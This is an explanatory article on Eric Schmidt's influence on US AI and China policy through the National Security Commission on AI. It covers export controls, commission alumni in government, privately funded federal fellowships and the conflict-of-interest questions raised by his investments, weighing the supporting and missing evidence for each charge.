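Export controls on chips went further than the commission had asked. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* concentrated on the machines that make chips. It called for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to generally refuse licenses to export the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, to China. For finished AI chips, it recommended only reporting requirements and "targeted end-use" limits to prevent human rights abuses. These limits depend on what the buyer will do with the chips, so most Chinese companies could have kept buying them.

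On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration banned sales to China of chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Allen (2023) calls the rules a reversal of nearly three decades of policy, partly because they applied regardless of the end use or end user. The commission had not proposed a general ban on AI chips and had warned that over-protection could stifle American innovation.

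The equipment rules are closer to the commission's advice, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. But this policy, too, was older than the commission's report. Wilse-Samson notes in *High Technology Competition* that the most advanced Dutch machines had been off limits to Chinese buyers since 2019. The commission probably helped make the case for extending that policy.

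### Commission members and staff in government

By then, some of the commission's people could act on its ideas themselves. Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He left four months before the chip rules came out and could have worked on their early stages, but the dates alone don't establish whether he did. The Examiner criticizes Matheny over staff with ties to a nonprofit whose backer, who was not Schmidt, had invested in the AI company Anthropic.

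Chris McGuire worked for the commission before becoming OSTP's senior adviser for international security. Emails cited by the Tech Transparency Project show that in the summer of 2021 he discussed America's Frontier Fund with Gilman Louie, a former colleague from the commission who was about to run the fund. Their work together may have given Louie faster access to the White House than an outsider would have had.

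Neither man needed Schmidt's help to get his post, because few people in Washington knew both AI and defence policy in 2021, and a new administration would have looked for them wherever they had worked. The commission had also borrowed staff from federal departments, and many of them presumably went back. Alumni can carry a commission's ideas into government for years, but they also answer to new bosses, and their presence in an office does not show where a particular policy came from.

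### Influence since 2025

Schmidt kept his access to Congress after Donald Trump returned to office. In April 2025 he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that AI data centres could need an extra 29 gigawatts of electricity by 2027, roughly the output of 29 large nuclear reactors. Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, called for faster permits and more power for data centres. It also stated, in line with Schmidt's views, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

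Schmidt's testimony probably did not cause the plan, because Trump had declared an energy emergency and ordered the plan in January, before Schmidt testified. The White House then received more than 10,000 public comments on it. By 2025, Schmidt's argument about China was so common in Washington that its appearance in a document is weak evidence of who put it there.

SCSP also meets officials at its yearly fair. Goldman saw large AI companies and the Washington establishment "fusing interests" there in 2025, but she was describing a whole industry. The fair is evidence of access to officials, but it doesn't show that SCSP influenced any particular decision.

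The defence bill is still the main route for AI law. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, from December 2025, while ETO, a research group that tracks AI laws, counts 37 AI-related sections.

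Section 1535 of the 2026 act resembles the commission's 2020 proposal for a high-level steering committee on AI. Congress told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must meet quarterly, study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing with it, and report by 31 January 2027, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The resemblance may reflect the commission's lasting influence, or it may just reflect how Congress responds when it is worried about a technology. Langevin and Stefanik named the commission as their source for the 2022 amendments, but the summary of section 1535 contains no such credit.

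Chip controls have moved away from Schmidt's position. The Trump administration agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD sell weaker AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for 25 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Constitution prohibits export taxes and that a statute bars fees for export licences. The commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and selling China better ones seems to conflict with that goal. Schmidt says he strongly favoured the controls, so he presumably does not have much influence over this administration's chip policy.

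### Talks with China

The commission also recommended two separate dialogues with China. One would be a regular science and technology dialogue, led by the State Department, where the two governments could cooperate on problems such as climate change and public health and raise their complaints about data and intellectual property. The other would cover military AI, so that trade disputes would not interrupt discussions about avoiding war. The commission also asked the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from China and Russia.

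Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the closest matches between the commission's advice and later policy, although human control was already US policy when the commission recommended it.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. No document connects the announcement with the commission's proposal. The Biden administration had already held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, so the 2026 negotiators had a more recent precedent. The commission's science dialogue was also meant to cover other subjects, from food safety to natural disasters. The incident channel looks more like a response to that year's hacks by AI agents than to the commission's 2021 proposal.

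## Privately funded fellows and conflicts of interest

Schmidt helped pay people who worked in the White House and federal agencies, and he urged the government to spend more on AI while he was investing in AI companies. These are his critics' two main complaints about his money. Neither practice was necessarily illegal, and much of the dispute is about how little the public could see and whether the money changed any decisions.

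### How the fellowships work

The 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow workers from universities, local or tribal governments and certain nonprofits, and the original employer can keep paying their salaries. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit, uses this law to place fellows through its Day One Project, which it launched in January 2020.

Donors give money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An agency tells FAS which job it wants to fill, and FAS recruits a fellow and pays all or part of the cost. The fellow then works in the agency beside career staff, according to FAS's recruitment page. The agency must also draw up an agreement covering the fellow's goals, pay and supervision, and how conflict-of-interest law applies, according to a 2023 letter from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley.

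Schmidt Futures could not sponsor fellows itself because the law excludes for-profit companies like Futures Action Network, the Delaware company that operates it, but it could give money to FAS, which was eligible. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* treats this as a deliberate workaround, partly because Tom Kalil, Schmidt Futures' chief innovation officer, discussed the exclusion in a 2019 podcast and called the IPA programme "very underappreciated". But Kalil had worked in the White House science office and may have just thought the programme was useful.

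Other groups have used the law in similar ways. From 2021 to 2023, a Washington nonprofit ran a programme to help agencies bring in private-sector experts, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024).

### Politico's two findings

In March 2022 the news site Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of OSTP, the White House science office. It also found that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office had been associates of Schmidt. The House Republican Conference repeated that figure in *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation*. "Associate" is a loose term, and Politico traced Schmidt's money to only two salaries.

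One of the two was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden, whose six-week FAS fellowship ended when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway* suggests that Schmidt was paying the chief of staff, but Grassley's account of the dates does not support that. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, adds that OSTP's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Two more officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired.

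Politico reported in December 2022 that Schmidt, working through FAS, had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials across the government. The Washington Times (2022) list includes jobs at the departments of Energy, Education, Transportation and Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission, although the article describes the positions as White House jobs. At least six fellows worked in an evaluation office at the General Services Administration.

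The programme later grew, and FAS had placed 50 fellows by June 2023, according to its tax filing, which Impala's *Federation of American Scientists* reproduces. By then FAS had also won its largest federal grant, to run a fellowship programme for the Department of Agriculture, so private donors were no longer the only funders of its fellowship work.

### The objections inside the science office

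OSTP's general counsel, Rachel Wallace, had objected months before the first article. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, who handled staffing, wrote in an email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff and that a colleague had already contacted Kalil. Kalil was then an unpaid consultant to OSTP and still worked at Schmidt Futures. Wallace replied that his involvement was "a significant conflict of interest, given his dual roles", and strongly advised Ho to find another way to hire Aidinoff. Politico reporter Alex Thompson published these extracts in posts that the partisan site Twitchy reproduces.

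OSTP replied that Ho had been in her post for only a week, and that Aidinoff had raised ethics concerns himself because she described the money as coming from Schmidt Futures. Ho could have described it that way by mistake because she was new, but that does not so easily explain why anyone had contacted Kalil, who worked for both the donor and the office that would receive the fellow.

Wallace filed a whistleblower complaint in March 2022. The Tech Transparency Project says it stemmed from Schmidt Futures' influence, but The Independent's *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office* describes a complaint mainly about Eric Lander, the office's former director, and his treatment of staff. Wallace first reported Lander in February 2021, then again in June, before the emails about Aidinoff. She also alleged that Lander let staff take outside funding against her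 advice. A White House official replied that ethics lawyers had approved the arrangements. A White House investigation found that Lander had bullied staff but that Wallace's demotion was appropriate. Her dispute with Lander is therefore poor evidence that anyone punished her for questioning Schmidt's role.

Lander had close ties to Schmidt. He had led the Broad Institute, which announced a $150 million gift from Schmidt weeks after Biden nominated Lander. The institute said the gift had been in preparation since early 2020. In July 2021, Schmidt Futures invited Lander and his family to a retreat in Montana and offered them seats on a chartered jet. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Lander's spokesperson said that Lander had repaid all applicable expenses and that White House lawyers had approved the trip.

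### Whether Schmidt chose the fellows

Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) says the company was one of 20 contributors to a fund run by a "neutral party". It denies that the company had any control over appointments or policies, and points out that OSTP had used pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years. A spokesperson later said that the company provided no more than 30 per cent of the Day One Project's money, according to InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*. The White House said that any suggestion that Schmidt or FAS influenced policy was false.

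Schmidt Futures funded 30 per cent of the project as a whole. If it also paid 30 per cent of the fellows' salaries, its money covered the equivalent of about seven of the 24 fellows, but its share of the fellowships could have been higher or lower. Outsiders can't check that share, because Schmidt Futures is a company and does not have to report its gifts to the tax authorities as a foundation does.

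Some evidence suggests that Schmidt Futures did more than donate money. The Tech Transparency Project cites a magazine article that credits Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the Day One Project. One fellow at the Education Department called himself a "Schmidt Impact Fellow" and advised Schmidt Futures. Another, Jonathan Lipman, worked for Schmidt Futures while a fellow at the General Services Administration. Schmidt Futures also paid for a Day One project on Pentagon budgeting that was to supply lists of candidates for a defence commission and its staff.

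This evidence does not fully support the watchdog's claim that Schmidt "inserted allies" across the government. The watchdog counts at least 24 fellows but identifies close ties to Schmidt for only about five, including the two at OSTP. It also suggests that FAS removed Lipman from its public list to hide his connection, because his name disappeared within days of Politico's first article. The timing is suspicious, but FAS also removed a fellow with no known link to Schmidt that summer, so it may have been updating the list.

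Much of the remaining case rests on overlapping interests. For example, FAS placed at least six fellows at the Energy Department to support clean energy, and Schmidt had invested in clean-energy companies. That gives him a possible motive, but the Tech Transparency Project does not identify any decision by a fellow that helped one of those companies.

A donor can have influence without instructing fellows, because paying for certain jobs makes it easier for agencies to fill them. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reports that Schmidt Futures funded people inside and outside government who worked on competition with China. A few extra staff could matter in a small office like OSTP, though probably much less in the Energy Department.

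In January 2023, Grassley wrote to ten departments, agencies and offices, according to COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*. He asked for lists of the fellows, their agreements, and agencies' communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures, all by 24 January. COSSA, an association that promotes social-science research, doubted the inquiry would get far while Democrats controlled the Senate. Grassley does not appear to have published any findings.

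### Schmidt's investments while he advised the government

Schmidt was a Special Government Employee as a member of the Defense Innovation Board and then as chair of the commission. Such employees can keep outside businesses, but a criminal law forbids them to take part "personally and substantially" in any "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) noted in a letter to the defence secretary that the penalties include up to five years in prison. Agencies can waive the restriction, and Michigan Public (2025) describes such waivers as routine paperwork in its report on David Sacks, who shaped AI policy for President Trump while keeping hundreds of technology investments.

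Under federal ethics rules, a "particular matter" generally does not include broad policies that affect a large and diverse group. A recommendation to buy one company's software would clearly count. A recommendation to spend $32 billion a year on civilian AI research probably would not, even if it raised the value of everything in the adviser's portfolio. Advice about a single industry, such as a tax credit for chipmakers, is harder to classify.

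CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Scoop's *Eric Schmidt*, a hostile opinion column, repeats the figure and quotes Walter Shaub of the Project on Government Oversight: "It's absolutely a conflict of interest." According to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a later press count found at least 57 companies but included investments by funds in which Schmidt only had a stake. He may not have chosen those companies or even known about them. A news report in the Sherbrooke Record found no indication that Schmidt had made money as a direct result of his commission work.

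Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military, is the critics' main example. Schmidt's venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in it, and the Air Force selected it for contracts worth up to $950 million. That sum was a ceiling on future orders, so it is a poor guide to what the company earned. Another of the firm's investments, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was chairing the commission. Warren does not show that Schmidt was involved in either award.

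The public could not have checked for these overlaps at the time. The commission withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's ethics disclosure when EPIC requested it. According to EPIC (2021), such forms usually run to a dozen pages at most. Schmidt had told the government about his investment in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI, but the public learned of it only from CNBC's article. His spokesperson said he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". That may well be true, in which case the rules allowed a commission chair to keep his investments secret from the people reading his recommendations.

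The other commissioners' interests were easier to see than Schmidt's. Anyone could find out which of them worked for Oracle or Amazon, and Winters notes that both companies regularly compete for defence contracts. Having them on the commission was at least as clear a conflict of interest as having Schmidt, but readers could take it into account.

Warren sent the Pentagon ten questions and asked for answers by 17 January 2023. She asked whether Schmidt or any other member had received a waiver, whether the Pentagon had known about his investments, and whether it had told him to sell any or step aside from related work. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its answers. Those answers would have settled much of the legal question, because a waiver could have made some of his participation lawful. Warren also promoted a bill to publish advisers' ethics and recusal information and to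 hold Special Government Employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff.

### America's Frontier Fund

Jordan Blashek of Schmidt Futures incorporated America's Frontier Fund (AFF) in September 2021, a month before the commission closed. AFF's chief executive, Gilman Louie, also chaired FAS's board. A press release that AFF later removed listed Schmidt among the fund's directors and "anchor funders". In its registration documents, AFF anticipated $100 million in federal contracts by the end of 2023.

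The Tech Transparency Project infers that Schmidt's allies could use the fund to direct public money to companies he already partly owned, but it gives no example. AFF told the watchdog in 2023 that "we have not applied for nor have we received any CHIPS Act funding", though the statement did not cover companies AFF might invest in. New Mexico's state investment council did approve $100 million for a fund that AFF managed.

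AFF also said that it "did not lobby" for the CHIPS and Science Act. Lobbying records show that it paid a law firm at least $140,000 in 2022, and that summer it urged readers on social media to "act now" on microelectronics. The law firm may have worked on other matters, but AFF was plainly part of the campaign for the act, even if it did not lobby.

Schmidt did not disclose a financial interest of his own when he called the bill "vital" in a July 2022 letter to the Wall Street Journal. His family foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron and Taiwan's TSMC. Any gain would have gone to the foundation, and the commission's ethics rules no longer applied to him because he was a private citizen by then, but readers would still have wanted to know about the shares.

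### The Chinese fund and the Beijing trip

In 2019, while Schmidt was warning about Chinese AI, another foundation he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that collects money from investors and passes it to a larger fund run by the Chinese private equity firm Hillhouse Capital. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* found the investment in tax filings. Hillhouse's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu, and the firm had led an investment in Yitu, whose face-recognition software Chinese police use.

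The commission's own final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth". By that measure, the foundation supplied about 0.03 per cent of the firm's money and would have had no real say in how it was invested. The investment is embarrassing, but it fits poorly with the charge that Schmidt shaped policy for profit, because tougher American measures against Chinese technology would probably have hurt it. The watchdog also suggests that Chinese AI companies may indirectly fund SCSP, which the same foundation supports. It infers this from the foundation's accounts, and the Hillhouse money is a small part of what Schmidt could draw on.

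The emails about Schmidt's November 2019 trip to China are potentially more serious. That September, a Schmidt Futures employee asked the commission's research director to suggest people Schmidt could meet about AI "in a personal capacity". The director was "happy to help out", and the employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page summary of interesting companies in Beijing. In China, Schmidt met Kai-Fu Lee and Neil Shen, two prominent investors in Chinese AI.

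Under Justice Department guidance, Special Government Employees may not ask subordinates to use official time for anything but official duties. A commission chair could have had good official reasons to meet Chinese AI investors, but the words "in a personal capacity" weaken that defence. However, the task recipients' names are hidden in the released emails, which also don't show what advice the commission's staff gave. SCSP declined to comment to the watchdog, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

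### How the charges compare

The trip comes closest to breaking a specific rule, but the best-supported complaint is that the public could not see Schmidt's interests while he was advising on AI spending. Most of the other complaints concern the appearance of a conflict, which is still a legitimate concern because people have less reason to trust advice when the adviser may profit from it.

| Charge | Type | Supporting evidence | Missing evidence |
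| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission staff helped plan a personal trip | Possible unlawful conduct | Emails containing the request and an offer of help | Who did the work, and whether they used official time |
| Schmidt took part in matters affecting his investments | Possible unlawful conduct | Overlap between his holdings and the commission's advice | A specific matter that required him to step aside, and any waivers |
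| Schmidt's AI investments | Interest undisclosed to the public | The withheld ethics form and the late news about Beacon | Any sign that he hid holdings from ethics officials |
| Schmidt Futures' gifts to the Day One Project | Amount undisclosed to the public | No public record of the sums | The company's share of fellows' pay |
| Fellows served Schmidt's interests | Appearance of conflict | The Aidinoff emails, Kalil's two jobs and fellows with Schmidt Futures roles | A decision that benefited one of his companies |
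| AFF could direct public money to his companies | Appearance of conflict | Shared leaders and plans for federal contracts | A federal payment that reached one of them |
| His foundation invested through Hillhouse | Appearance of conflict | Tax filings | Any effect on his advice |

### Schmidt's interests since the commission

Schmidt faced similar questions over the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which he joined after the AI commission closed. He had biotechnology investments, and Shaub complained that Congress had set up the new body "without adequate safeguards against conflicts of interest". Warren (2023) used Schmidt as an example again in a letter about the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. She argued that part-time officials could shape policy there to benefit their full-time employers, and cited Schmidt's account of using his "connections" from the AI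 commission.

Schmidt's defence interests have become more direct. An opinion piece on the site Transcend accuses him of using an article about AI weapons to promote his own investments. It names White Stork, which makes drones for Ukraine, and Relativity Space, a rocket company with military contracts. He may have invested because he expects drones to dominate future wars, but he stands to gain if the Pentagon agrees with him.

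The link is weaker for energy. Schmidt testified in 2025 that data centres would need far more electricity. The Tech Transparency Project's 2022 list of his energy investments included an online electricity marketplace, a battery maker and a solar company in Africa. None of these would obviously benefit from new power plants for American data centres, though the list doesn't cover later investments that might.
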